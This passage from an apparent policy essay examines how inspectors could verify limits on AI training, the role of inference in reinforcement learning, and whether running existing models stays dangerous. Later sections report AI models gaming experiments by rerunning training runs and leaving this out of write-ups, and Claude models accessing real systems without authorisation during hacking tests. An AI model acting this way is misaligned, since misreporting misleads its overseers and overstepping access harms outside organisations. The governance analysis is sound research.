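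Disguised workloads are even harder to classify. The classifier was trained on workloads from operators who had no reason to hide anything, but a state that breaks an agreement could write its code to disguise what it is running. Scher and Thiergart expect that competent states could probably fool such classifiers "with minor performance penalties". Nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers detect disguised workloads.

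Scher and Thiergart propose a stricter test, in which inspectors would get temporary access to the code and record the power use and traffic of one approved job, such as a particular model running on a particular cluster. They would then raise an alarm if later readings strayed too far from the recording. The operator would have to match that specific pattern, which is harder than looking roughly like inference. But inspectors would see valuable secrets while making the recording, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that the inspectors might have to live on site for a time with restricted communications. Each new model or major software update could also require a new recording.

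### Checking the work by repeating it

Inspectors can get more convincing evidence by repeating part of the work. The operator keeps a log of what its chips did, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen entries on a computer they trust. If an entry is accurate, running the same model on the same input should give the recorded answer again.

Language models complicate this because they choose each token partly at random, and different chips round numbers slightly differently. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method that logs the seed of the random number generator, so a separate server can calculate how likely the declared model was to choose each token. The method was designed to catch thieves who hide a model's weights in its answers. For a model with 30 billion weights and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, thieves could still use less than 0.5% of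 the information in the answers for smuggling, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long. The same check should also reveal whether an answer came from a different model, but it cannot show what the chips did when they were not producing the logged answers.

Inspectors therefore have to account for the chips' time as well. They count the chips, add up the hours that the verified work would have taken, and check whether the remaining hours are enough for a forbidden run. In a large data centre, even a small gap could be enough. At 40% of top speed, 100,000 H100s can do 10^24 operations in about seven hours, which is 0.08% of a year. If secret training took up that share of the year and the operator covered it with false entries, inspectors would need about 3,800 random samples to have a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry. That is manageable if the log covers every chip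 and repeating an entry reliably exposes a false one.

Deciding where to repeat the work is harder. The inspectors' computer needs the operator's model weights and some users' conversations, so the operator must be sure that the computer leaks nothing. The inspectors must also be sure that the operator has not tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

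### Access, speed and durability

| | What inspectors need | How soon | What would wear it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow links between pods | Visits and cameras, but no code | Under 2 years | Training methods that communicate less, and better algorithms for a single pod |
| Expiring licences | No regular access, but control over renewal | About a year for a weak version, several years for a strong one | Physical tampering |
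| FlexHEG | No direct access to code, because the secure processor does the checking | Under 2 years for an early version, several years for high security | Physical tampering, though regulators can update the rules |
| Classifying by power and traffic | Meter readings, plus temporary access to code for the stricter version | Now, if operators cooperate | Deliberate disguise, and changes in how models run |
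| Repeating declared work | Logs, weights and some user data | Once both sides have a data centre they trust | Gaps in the logs |

If a government had to act within two years, slow links would be the best candidate. They need no new chips or access to secrets, and inspectors can check cables by looking at them. They are also easy to reverse, which would make a country more willing to accept them but also make it easier for that country to leave the agreement. Another weakness, according to O'Gara and colleagues, is that tampering with a few devices might be enough to connect many pods, whereas a lock has to be broken on every chip.

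Slow links would also give the other methods more time to work. In an ordinary data centre with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 operations could finish in seven hours, before any inspector had looked at the log. If the same chips were split into isolated pods of 128, one pod would need seven and a half months for that run. Inspectors would have to repeat about as many samples in total, since there would be nearly 800 pods to check, but they could find the violation before the model was finished.

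## How much of making a new model is already inference?

Developers now make new models partly by running existing ones. In reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason and use tools, generating text often takes more than half of the training time and sometimes over 90%. Generating text needs no backward pass, so an inference-only chip could do it. Pre-training, by contrast, consists almost entirely of forward and backward passes over existing text.

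### Rollouts, written training data and tests

Reinforcement learning begins with rollouts, which are attempts at a task. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem, and 4 are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives each right attempt +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The backward pass then changes the weights so that the tokens in the right attempts become more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The new weights go back to the chips that generate text for the next round of attempts.

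If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, no attempt scores above or below the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, discarded such groups and kept generating until they had enough groups with both right and wrong attempts. They expect inference to take a growing share of the work, because a model rarely succeeds at hard tasks and has to make many attempts for each useful one.

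Models also write training text. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, its teacher. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned their model on about 217 billion tokens of examples, which included reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Training on a token takes three times as many operations per weight as writing it, so the two take the same number of operations when the teacher uses three times as many weights as the student. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights, about three times the student's 12 billion. If it wrote all of that text, the writing took about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, about as many as one pass of training on it.

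A chip with permanent weights, like those from Taalas, would suit this work because the teacher model does not change while it generates data. The student can later become a teacher. A guest essay in ChinaTalk describes a loop in which reasoning models generate data that improves the next base model, which developers then turn into a better reasoning model.

Scoring and testing take inference too. Before training INTELLECT-3, Senghaas and colleagues used small models to make nearly 900,000 attempts at problems in maths, code, science and logic, then removed the easy problems. During training, a judge model with 7 billion weights rechecked maths answers that a simpler program had marked wrong. Judging usually takes much less computation than generating. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave a judge model of the same size four dedicated GPUs, which were busy only 7.4% of the time.

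### How long rollouts take

The length of the answers explains much of the variation between runs. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two rounds of reinforcement learning on models with 8 billion and 30 billion weights. In a brief first round, generating text took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one, which spent 41% on training. In the second round, where the models wrote longer chains of reasoning, generation took 81% and 87%.

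Other measurements mostly fall between these extremes or above them. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a model with 7 billion weights. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a code model and 91% for a maths model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier figures of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%.

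Time is divided differently when developers train agents that work with software. When Gao, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs, generation took only 54% of each step and training took 23%. Most of the rest went to starting test environments and other overhead. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in its own setup a training step took about as long as its rollouts. Running the two at the same time on separate GPUs saved 25 to 50% of the time, far less than the three- to fivefold speedup engineers often repeat.

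These are shares of time, and shares of arithmetic can be quite different. If developers used every attempt exactly once, generation would be only a quarter of the arithmetic (2 operations per weight out of 8). It takes a larger share of the time because decoding mostly waits for memory and a few very long answers hold up the rest. In one test in *EfficientRollout*, 99% of the answers were ready within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. The percentages therefore depend on the hardware, and a chip built for fast decoding would reduce them.

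### Separate hardware for generating and updating

INTELLECT-2 shows how far apart the two jobs can be. Its developer, Prime Intellect, used a central cluster to train a model with 32 billion weights and let volunteers around the world generate the rollouts on their own GPUs. Each round went as follows:

1. The central cluster sent out the latest weights. This was 62 GB of data, and it took an average of 14 minutes to reach all the volunteers.
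2. The volunteers' machines made 16 attempts at each of 256 maths or coding problems, or 4,096 attempts in all.
3. Trusted machines checked samples of the work, to catch volunteers who used a different model or cut answers short.
4. The central cluster trained on the accepted attempts for about 22 minutes, while the volunteers were already generating the next batch.

Because of the overlap, the volunteers worked with weights that were at least two rounds old. In an earlier test on a small model, Jaghouar and colleagues had found that delays of up to four rounds did no harm. In the main runs, inference took 4 to 4.5 times as much computation as training, or about 80% of the total.

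The finished model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its instruction-following score fell from 83.4 to 81.5. QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. The run is good evidence that separate hardware works, but weak evidence of how much a developer can achieve with it.

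The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026), from the coding company Cursor, provides stronger evidence. It describes reinforcement learning on a model with about a trillion weights, using inference clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. Each inference cluster downloaded the changes to the weights from ordinary cloud storage. At 16 bits per weight, the whole model is about 2,000 GB, but the changes at each step compressed to "a handful of gigabytes".

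This compression works because reinforcement learning changes each weight very little. The chips that generate text use a copy of the weights rounded to 16 bits, and a tiny change usually rounds back to the same number, so the training cluster only has to send the weights whose rounded value has changed. For a smaller model, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports cutting the data sent from 14 GB to 140 MB with no loss of information.

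Slow links between pods would therefore hinder reinforcement learning much less than pre-training. Sending 140 MB at 1 megabit a second takes about 19 minutes, less time than one round of INTELLECT-2. For a trillion-weight model, however, sending 5 GB of changes would take 11 hours, so the limit would still slow work on the largest models considerably.

### What a developer with many inference chips gains

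Several developers have published how they divided their hardware. The last column shows how many training chips a developer would still need if inference chips took over the rollouts. The INTELLECT-2 figure is a share of computation, and the others are shares of GPUs.

| Run | Source | Share for rollouts | Training chips still needed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA, a model that operates computers | *Qwen-CUA* (2026) | 50% | 50 |
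| INTELLECT-3 | Senghaas and colleagues | 73% | 27 |
| INTELLECT-2 | Jaghouar and colleagues | about 80% | about 20 |
| A production run on over 3,000 GPUs | Gao, Zhao and colleagues | 83% | 17 |

If inference is 80% of the computing, a developer that would otherwise need 10,000 training chips needs only 2,000, plus enough inference chips to replace the other 8,000. A developer that already owns 10,000 training chips could use them all for updates and do five times as much reinforcement learning.

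Even a developer with no training chips would benefit. Suppose an inference-only chip generates rollouts as cheaply as an ordinary accelerator but makes updates ten times as expensive. Updates are only a fifth of the work, so the whole run costs 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times as much. If updates were a hundred times as expensive, the run would cost about 21 times as much. To make reinforcement learning as a whole ten times as expensive, a designer would need to make updates 46 times as expensive.

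Chips built for fast decoding can also make the rollouts cheaper. In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used Nvidia's H20 for rollouts and the faster H800 for updates. Per dollar of rent, the H20 was 2.7 times as good as the H800 at rollouts, while the H800 was 3.1 times as good at training. For the same budget, a mixture of the two took at most two-thirds as long as either chip alone.

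The advantage depends on the task. An agent that takes dozens of short turns has to process a growing history at each turn, which is prefill rather than decode. On such a task, Gao, Zhao and colleagues found that H800s could finish the rollouts in about half the time of H20s of equal cost. A chip with very little arithmetic capacity would therefore be less useful for training agents than for training models that think at length before giving a single answer.

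Some designs would block rollouts as well as updates. A chip with permanent weights cannot generate attempts from a model that changes every few minutes, unless the changes are confined to a rewritable adapter. Weight memory that takes an hour to rewrite is a weaker barrier. Senghaas and colleagues accepted attempts from weights up to 8 steps old, and each step took about 25 minutes, so weights stayed usable for about 3.3 hours. A chip that spent an hour of that time rewriting its weights could generate attempts for the other 2.3 hours. If rewriting took a day, the weights would be out of date before the chip could use them.

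A lock that accepts only approved models would stop rollouts too. Neither the lock nor permanent weights would stop an approved model from writing training data for another model.

Without a lock, inspectors would struggle to tell rollouts from ordinary service. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single inference system that handles customers' requests, internal tests and rollouts. The chips do the same work in each case. Frequent weight changes could reveal the rollouts, but an inspector would need some access to the system to see those changes.

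### Pre-training remains ordinary training

Reinforcement learning has to start with a model that already succeeds at some of the tasks, and producing that model requires pre-training. Inference-only chips help little with pre-training. If a developer split its computation equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and rollouts took 80% of the reinforcement learning computation, inference would make up 40% of the total. The developer would still need training chips for the other 60%.

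The runs above seem to need little compute partly because somebody else had already done the pre-training. Qwen-CUA's reinforcement learning took about 61,440 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200. Even if those chips had run at 40% of their top speed throughout, they would have done about 9 × 10^22 operations, roughly a seventieth of the pre-training of Llama 3 70B. That is just below the post-training limit of 10^23 operations in MIRI's draft agreement.

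A restriction on training chips would therefore still hinder a developer that wants a better base model than any it can obtain. It would hinder developers less where others give strong models away. INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 all began with open-weight models made by Chinese companies. On Cursor's own coding test, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for its base model, Kimi K2.5, 58.2 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Cursor designed the test around its own product, and Composer 2's lead over its base model was smaller on public tests. Cursor also did further pre-training on code first, so inference does not account for all of the improvement.

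A country that buys inference-only chips can keep downloading newer base models as long as companies elsewhere release them. Under an agreement that stops pre-training everywhere, there would be no new base models, but developers could keep improving the existing ones with reinforcement learning unless the agreement also limited that.

### Models that learn while they serve

All these systems still have separate phases for generating text and changing weights. Test-time training combines them, and it avoids the growing amount of computation that attention needs for long texts. The model processes a document in pieces. After each piece, it measures how badly it predicted the text, runs a backward pass and updates some of its weights. The weights then hold some of the information from earlier pieces, so attention only covers the most recent text.

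In *Mutable Inference*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a model of this kind with 3 billion weights. It reads 1,024 tokens at a time, attends to the last 8,192, and updates the feed-forward weights in the last 8 of its 32 layers. For texts of 128,000 tokens, the updates reduced the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of 11.26 equally likely tokens to 10.87. On an Nvidia B200, the forward passes alone were 2.5 times as fast as full attention, but learning took 54% of the total time, which cancelled most of that gain.

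Their proposed chip, published in November 2026, does the learning when it would otherwise be idle. During attention, a chip's matrix units often wait while another circuit applies softmax. On Amazon's Inferentia2, the matrix unit was active for only 27% of the time spent processing one layer. On a simulated chip similar to Google's TPU v5e, the matrix products for learning would fit into a third of the idle time.

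The idle moments are short, so the design can pause a backward calculation between blocks of 32 numbers and resume it later. The backward pass starts from the last layer, but the next piece of text goes through the earlier layers first, so the chip lets four of the eight changing layers use weights that are one piece out of date. This preserves 99.3% of the benefit of learning. Small extra circuits handle the gradients of softmax, which would otherwise overload the chip's general arithmetic unit.

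In simulation, learning did not slow the chip's forward passes. The added circuits took up 1.5% of the chip's core area, and learning raised the energy per token by an average of about 38% across nine models. Nobody has built the chip, though Gao, Dai and colleagues designed the new circuits in enough detail to estimate their size. They simulated the chip reading only one long text at a time. A chip serving many users would need a separate set of changed weights for each conversation, so it could no longer read those weights once and use them for everyone.

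### Can anyone still draw the line on such a chip?

The circuits no longer provide a way to separate inference from training. The chip can calculate both backward products, keep high-precision copies of its weights and run a standard optimizer, all of which designers of an inference-only chip would try to leave out. The restriction to the last eight layers comes from the model, not the hardware. In another test, the simulated chip trained adapters in all 32 layers and still ran its forward passes at full speed.

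The idle time adds up across a large fleet. Learning used about 31% of the simulated chip's matrix capacity, or roughly 120 trillion 8-bit operations a second. An H100 training at 40% of its top 8-bit speed does about 790 trillion. In principle, 100,000 of these chips could do as much arithmetic for training as 15,000 H100s while still serving customers. That is an upper estimate, since it assumes that the chips process long texts all day and that what they learn can be combined, which the simulations did not cover.

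A rule could instead depend on what happens to the changed weights. If the chip erases them at the end of a conversation, they work as memory, much like a KV cache. If the operator merges the changes from many conversations into one lasting model, the operator is using the fleet for a training run. MIRI's draft agreement would count both as training, but a single conversation would be far too small to need approval.

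Merging requires the chips to communicate. One isolated chip that spent a year learning in its idle time would do about 4 × 10^21 operations, less than half the draft agreement's monitoring threshold. For hardware like this, limiting the links between chips would restrict training more reliably than any limit on what each chip can calculate.

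## Could running existing models bring the same dangers as training new ones?

Suppose a restriction on training worked perfectly, so that nobody could change a model's weights on any large group of chips. Every finished model would still run, and the chips that used to train models would be free to run them too. The case that much of the danger would remain rests on four claims:

1. A model becomes more capable when it uses more computation on each question.
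2. The chips freed from training could run a very large number of copies.
3. Those copies could do AI research.
4. Models that already exist can do serious harm.

AI could keep improving during a halt to training if enough capable copies of existing models can do AI research. A halt also wouldn't prevent harm from existing models if they are already dangerous.

Much of the reasoning about computation and copies comes from *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) by Ord, a researcher at Oxford. Ord separates inference that helps train a model, such as the rollouts in reinforcement learning, from inference that serves users. A perfect restriction on training would make rollouts pointless, because nobody could use them to change the weights, but it would not affect the computation a model spends on a user's question.

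### What more computation per question can do

A language model can use more computation on a question by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and choosing among them. According to 2023 research that Ord cites, ten times as much computation per question improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. His example is a model trained with 10^24 operations, which is also the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft agreement. With 10,000 times as much computation per question, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 operations, assuming a value near the middle of the range. At the low end, it would perform like a model trained with only 81 times as many operations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), or about 8 × 10^25.

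Repeated attempts show why the gains level off. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and a program can check the answers. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%, so further attempts add almost nothing. If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, 500 attempts give it a 0.05% chance of finding a right answer. Without a checker, the model could choose its most common answer, but if 40% of its attempts give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one, more attempts make it more likely to choose the wrong one.

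Ord therefore expects the largest gains in fields like mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify. He reports that performance often stops rising once computation per question has grown by a few factors of ten, and that getting past this plateau takes substantial research. Companies have done some of that research, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

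The game of Go offers an unusually clean measurement of how much inference can improve a system whose weights are fixed. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a search that ran the network thousands of times for each move. Ord gives the system's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, as 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are in the low 3,000s. With the same weights, additional inference therefore raised the system from professional level to far above any human player.

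But producing those weights took a great deal of training. In each of about 1,160 rounds, DeepMind's program played 25,000 games using search, then trained the network to imitate the stronger play that search produced. The improved network made the next round's search stronger. On inference-only chips, a developer would get the benefit of search once but could not train the network on the results, so play would not keep improving from round to round.

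Ord's exchange rate between inference and pre-training predates the first reasoning models, so it may be quite inaccurate for the models of 2026. Developers still find that the extra computation matters. For example, OpenAI plots results in its GPT-5.6 safety documentation as curves across levels of reasoning effort, because a single score gives a less complete picture.

The plateau may also be high enough to worry about. Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem posed in 1859, came after an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which collects such cases, warns that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into training the model, choosing the problem and checking the solution. Even so, Claude did the mathematics during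 inference.

### How many copies could the freed chips run?

Training Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens took about as much arithmetic as generating 45 trillion tokens. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that is 5.8 million tokens a second. If each copy generates 100 tokens a second, or about 75 words, the same chips could run about 58,000 copies. The model's size does not affect this number, because a larger model takes proportionally more arithmetic both to train and to run.

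Real generation is less efficient, since memory bandwidth usually limits its speed. About 2,000 H100s, working at 40% of their top speed, could do this training in 90 days. Suppose the owner then uses them in groups of eight to run the finished model at 8 bits per weight. If every copy generates 100 tokens a second, a group has 10 milliseconds per token and can read at most 268 GB from memory in that time. The weights account for 70 GB, which leaves 198 GB for the copies' KV caches. That is enough for about 150 copies per group if each has 4,000 tokens in context, but only 4 if each has 128,000, as an agent on a long project might.

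| What limits the chips | Copies at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic only, at the same efficiency as training | 58,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, 4,000 tokens of text per copy | about 38,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, 128,000 tokens of text per copy | about 1,000 |

The two lower figures are still optimistic, because they are based on chips always reading memory at full speed and spending no time processing new input. Models with smaller KV caches would do better on long texts.

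Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies. That is plausible for a large company running a model of this size. A cluster of 200,000 H100s, as many GPUs as Colossus had in early 2025, is a hundred times larger than the one in the calculation, so it could run nearly 4 million copies with short texts, or about 100,000 with long ones. Amodei also thinks that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. At the low end of that range, 1,000 copies would do as much work as 10,000 people, provided the work was as good.

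An owner cannot both run the maximum number of copies and spend the maximum computation on each question. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much computation, the chips can do only 1% as many tasks. An hour's work by one copy is 360,000 tokens. Spending 10,000 times as much computation on the same task would take 3.6 billion tokens and occupy all 38,000 copies for about 16 minutes, so the cluster could do about 90 such tasks a day. That would not replace a large workforce, but it might be enough for someone who wants a few very valuable answers, such as a new training method or a way into a rival's computers.

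### Can existing models do AI research?

So far, models do badly when they do a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published that method, but neither model had seen the paper.

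On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper did better but still fell short of the original result, so implementing ideas seems to be a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

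Both models also exaggerated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. This matters for the argument from numbers because, if a person has to check every claim, 38,000 copies would produce far more claims than anyone could check, and the useful output would depend on the number of human checkers.

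*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies. In each, agents worked for six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. These samples are small, with three research questions between them. Owen and Bye expect scores to rise, since recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

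Models seem to be much more useful as assistants. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the old pace, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 times that METR considers 95% likely. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

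Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But there is little doubt that models are speeding up AI research, and this is compatible with their poor results on whole projects. Models can speed up research considerably by writing code and running experiments, even while people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers.

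The acceleration at Anthropic happened in a company with plenty of chips for training, which a halt would take away. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula to separate the two influences:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Labour here means work by people and by AI, and computing means what researchers use to test their ideas. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research computing as AI made its staff more productive. On that assumption, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half, and restricting research computing looks like a more effective policy.

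The formula gives a rough idea of how a halt would affect progress. If copies of existing models multiplied research labour by 10 and the computing stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If the halt also cut the computing available for experiments to a hundredth, progress would be less than half as fast as before. With 100 times the labour and a hundredth of the computing, it would be about 1.6 times as fast. Nobody has tested the formula under conditions this extreme, and it probably overstates how far labour can replace experiments, because even a large number of researchers may not get far if they can't find out which of their ideas work.

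Some experiments would still be possible, because no agreement could remove every small computer. If the GPUs in Epoch AI's test were H100s running at 40% of their top speed, 3,000 GPU-hours would be about 4 × 10^21 operations, less than half the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft agreement. The draft separately restricts research into better training methods, but that rule would be hard to enforce against copies of a model working inside a company.

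Copies can also work on problems that need no training runs, such as mathematics or more efficient inference software. Developers could use anything the copies discovered about training as soon as the halt ended or somebody broke it. These discoveries would also weaken any restriction that only makes training more expensive. If AI doubled the pace at which algorithms improve, the improvements would offset a tenfold increase in training costs in about one year instead of two.

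Developers disagree about how close their own models are to dramatically accelerating AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its internal threshold for dramatic acceleration, meaning progress at twice the earlier rate that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google says Gemini 4 Argon has not reached Google's comparable thresholds. In August 2025, MIRI reasonably doubted that existing models could speed up AI research by much, but METR's findings make that doubt hard to rely on now.

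### Harm from models that already exist

Extra computation per question makes some kinds of misuse easier. Ord gives the example of someone who has stolen a model and wants information about chemical or biological weapons. That person needs excellent answers to only a few questions, so the cost of each answer is hardly an obstacle. With the extra computation, more existing models become good enough for this purpose.

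Models can also do damage that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake left it connected to the real internet. Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026) summarises the first three cases Anthropic disclosed. One model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

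The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds before release, and one was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had also asked them to hack something. The cases are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, but good evidence about what the models can do if somebody removes the safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames the company's own operational security and two faults in the models, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It also mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

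Such behaviour was rare. Anthropic found the first three cases in a search of about 141,000 test transcripts, or about one in 47,000. But running many copies of a model can make rare events common. If 38,000 copies each did one task of this kind a day, the same rate would produce an incident on most days. Ordinary work should be much safer than a hacking test without safeguards, so this is not a forecast.

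A perfect restriction on training would affect these dangers in two opposite ways. It would prevent criminals from fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals, at least on the restricted chips. It would also prevent developers from training a fault out of a model that people were already using. They would have to rely on filters, monitoring and limits on what the model can reach, or stop running the model altogether. (MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem by allowing post-training up to 10^23 operations.)

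### What a halt to training would still achieve

The best reason to stop training, even if inference stays risky, is to break a feedback loop. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the recent acceleration compounds. It can compound only if better models help make still better ones, which requires training. The technology site The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. With inference-only chips, Sol could have planned that work and written the code, but it could not have run the training.

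Past progress also suggests that fixed weights limit what a model can do. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists METR's estimates of the longest tasks that models complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The estimate rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Each increase came with a new model. Newer models also use more computation per task, so training does not explain the whole increase, but nobody has got GPT-3.5 to complete 12-hour tasks by letting it think for longer.

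A model with fixed weights can still become more capable by keeping notes, building up a library of programs and using new tools. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that much of an agent's ability comes from such additions. An organisation of copies could therefore go on improving for some time, as a company does when its staff stay the same but its procedures get better.

Inference is also easier to stop than the spread of a trained model. Once a developer has paid to train a model, anyone with the weights can copy them for almost nothing. Running the model uses chip time and electricity for every task, and it stops when someone switches off the chips. Ord adds that when ability depends on heavy inference, the first AI systems to match human workers may cost more than the workers do. Policymakers could then see demonstrations of these systems, and safety researchers could study them,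 before the systems transformed the economy.

The argument's weak point is that inference does not need one large site. Ord expects it to spread across many data centres and owners, which would make data-centre monitoring, export controls and checks on customers less effective. To be able to cut off inference in an emergency, a government would need to know in advance where most of the chips are. The inspections that an agreement on training requires would provide much of that information.

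The value of the extra time would depend on what safety researchers could do with it. They could mostly rely on inference to test models, study their internal workings and build better monitors. But they would have to train models to find out whether a new method produces better behavior, and most of their larger experiments would be restricted like everyone else's.

### Rules for inference itself

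Existing laws mostly count the computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law uses 10^26. Ansari finds that the European threshold, a revoked American threshold and the emerging British rules all leave out inference. However, Ord notes that the EU's code of practice requires developers to consider inference when they assess a model's risks.

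Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference. He also suggests basing rules on what a model can do when it has a large budget for each task, and requiring companies to disclose the abilities of models they use only internally. These proposals would identify dangerous models, but they would not limit how many copies anyone runs.

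Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms that could govern inference directly and rates how ready each is. For 15 of them, including all seven that could enforce a rule, the underlying technology is in commercial use at a major provider. Ansari also considers 12 types of opponent, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds tools around it. The last column of this selection counts the types against which each mechanism is adequate, partly effective or inadequate, leaving out those to which it does not apply.

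| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate / partial / inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the tokens in each request | In use | 3 / 1 / 2 |
| Identifying customers and tracing their requests | In use | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Limiting how fast each customer can use a model | In use | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| Filtering or blocking dangerous outputs | In use | 2 / 5 / 5 |
| Suspending a running model | In use | 2 / 5 / 2 |
| Proof from a secure part of the chip that a stated model ran | 2 to 3 years | 2 / 6 / 1 |
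| Mathematical proof that a stated model produced an answer | 5 to 10 years | 0 / 0 / 3 |
| Measuring the power each request uses | Speculative | 0 / 0 / 6 |

Ansari's "in use" rating means only that the technology exists, not that a regulator could rely on it. Providers built most of these tools for billing, security or customer service. Ansari made the ratings alone, mainly from the documentation of four American providers. A second person who rated 7 of the 20 agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

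The tools would need changes before they could detect a large research effort by copies of a model. A provider can count one customer's tokens, but the customer can divide the work among many accounts or several providers. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, so an investigator might see only the last month of a year-long project. Some customers can also get approval to have their content left out of the logs. Closer monitoring would mean reading more private conversations. Providers' controls also don't apply to a model that someone runs on their own hardware.

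The outlook is worse for an agreement between states, because Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Such a state controls the servers, writes the logs and can switch off the filters. Inspectors would need evidence from the hardware instead, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari's earlier survey from April 2026, concluded that the hardware mechanisms most needed for treaties are also the least mature. The survey recommends aiming, as nuclear inspectors do, for equipment that reveals tampering, because equipment that no state could tamper with is probably out of reach.

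Limits on training and rules for inference would support each other in one respect. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, though not those a provider applies from outside. Hardware that prevented fine-tuning would therefore make the internal safeguards last longer. But fine-tuning is the hardest part of training to prevent, because much of it can be done with forward passes alone.
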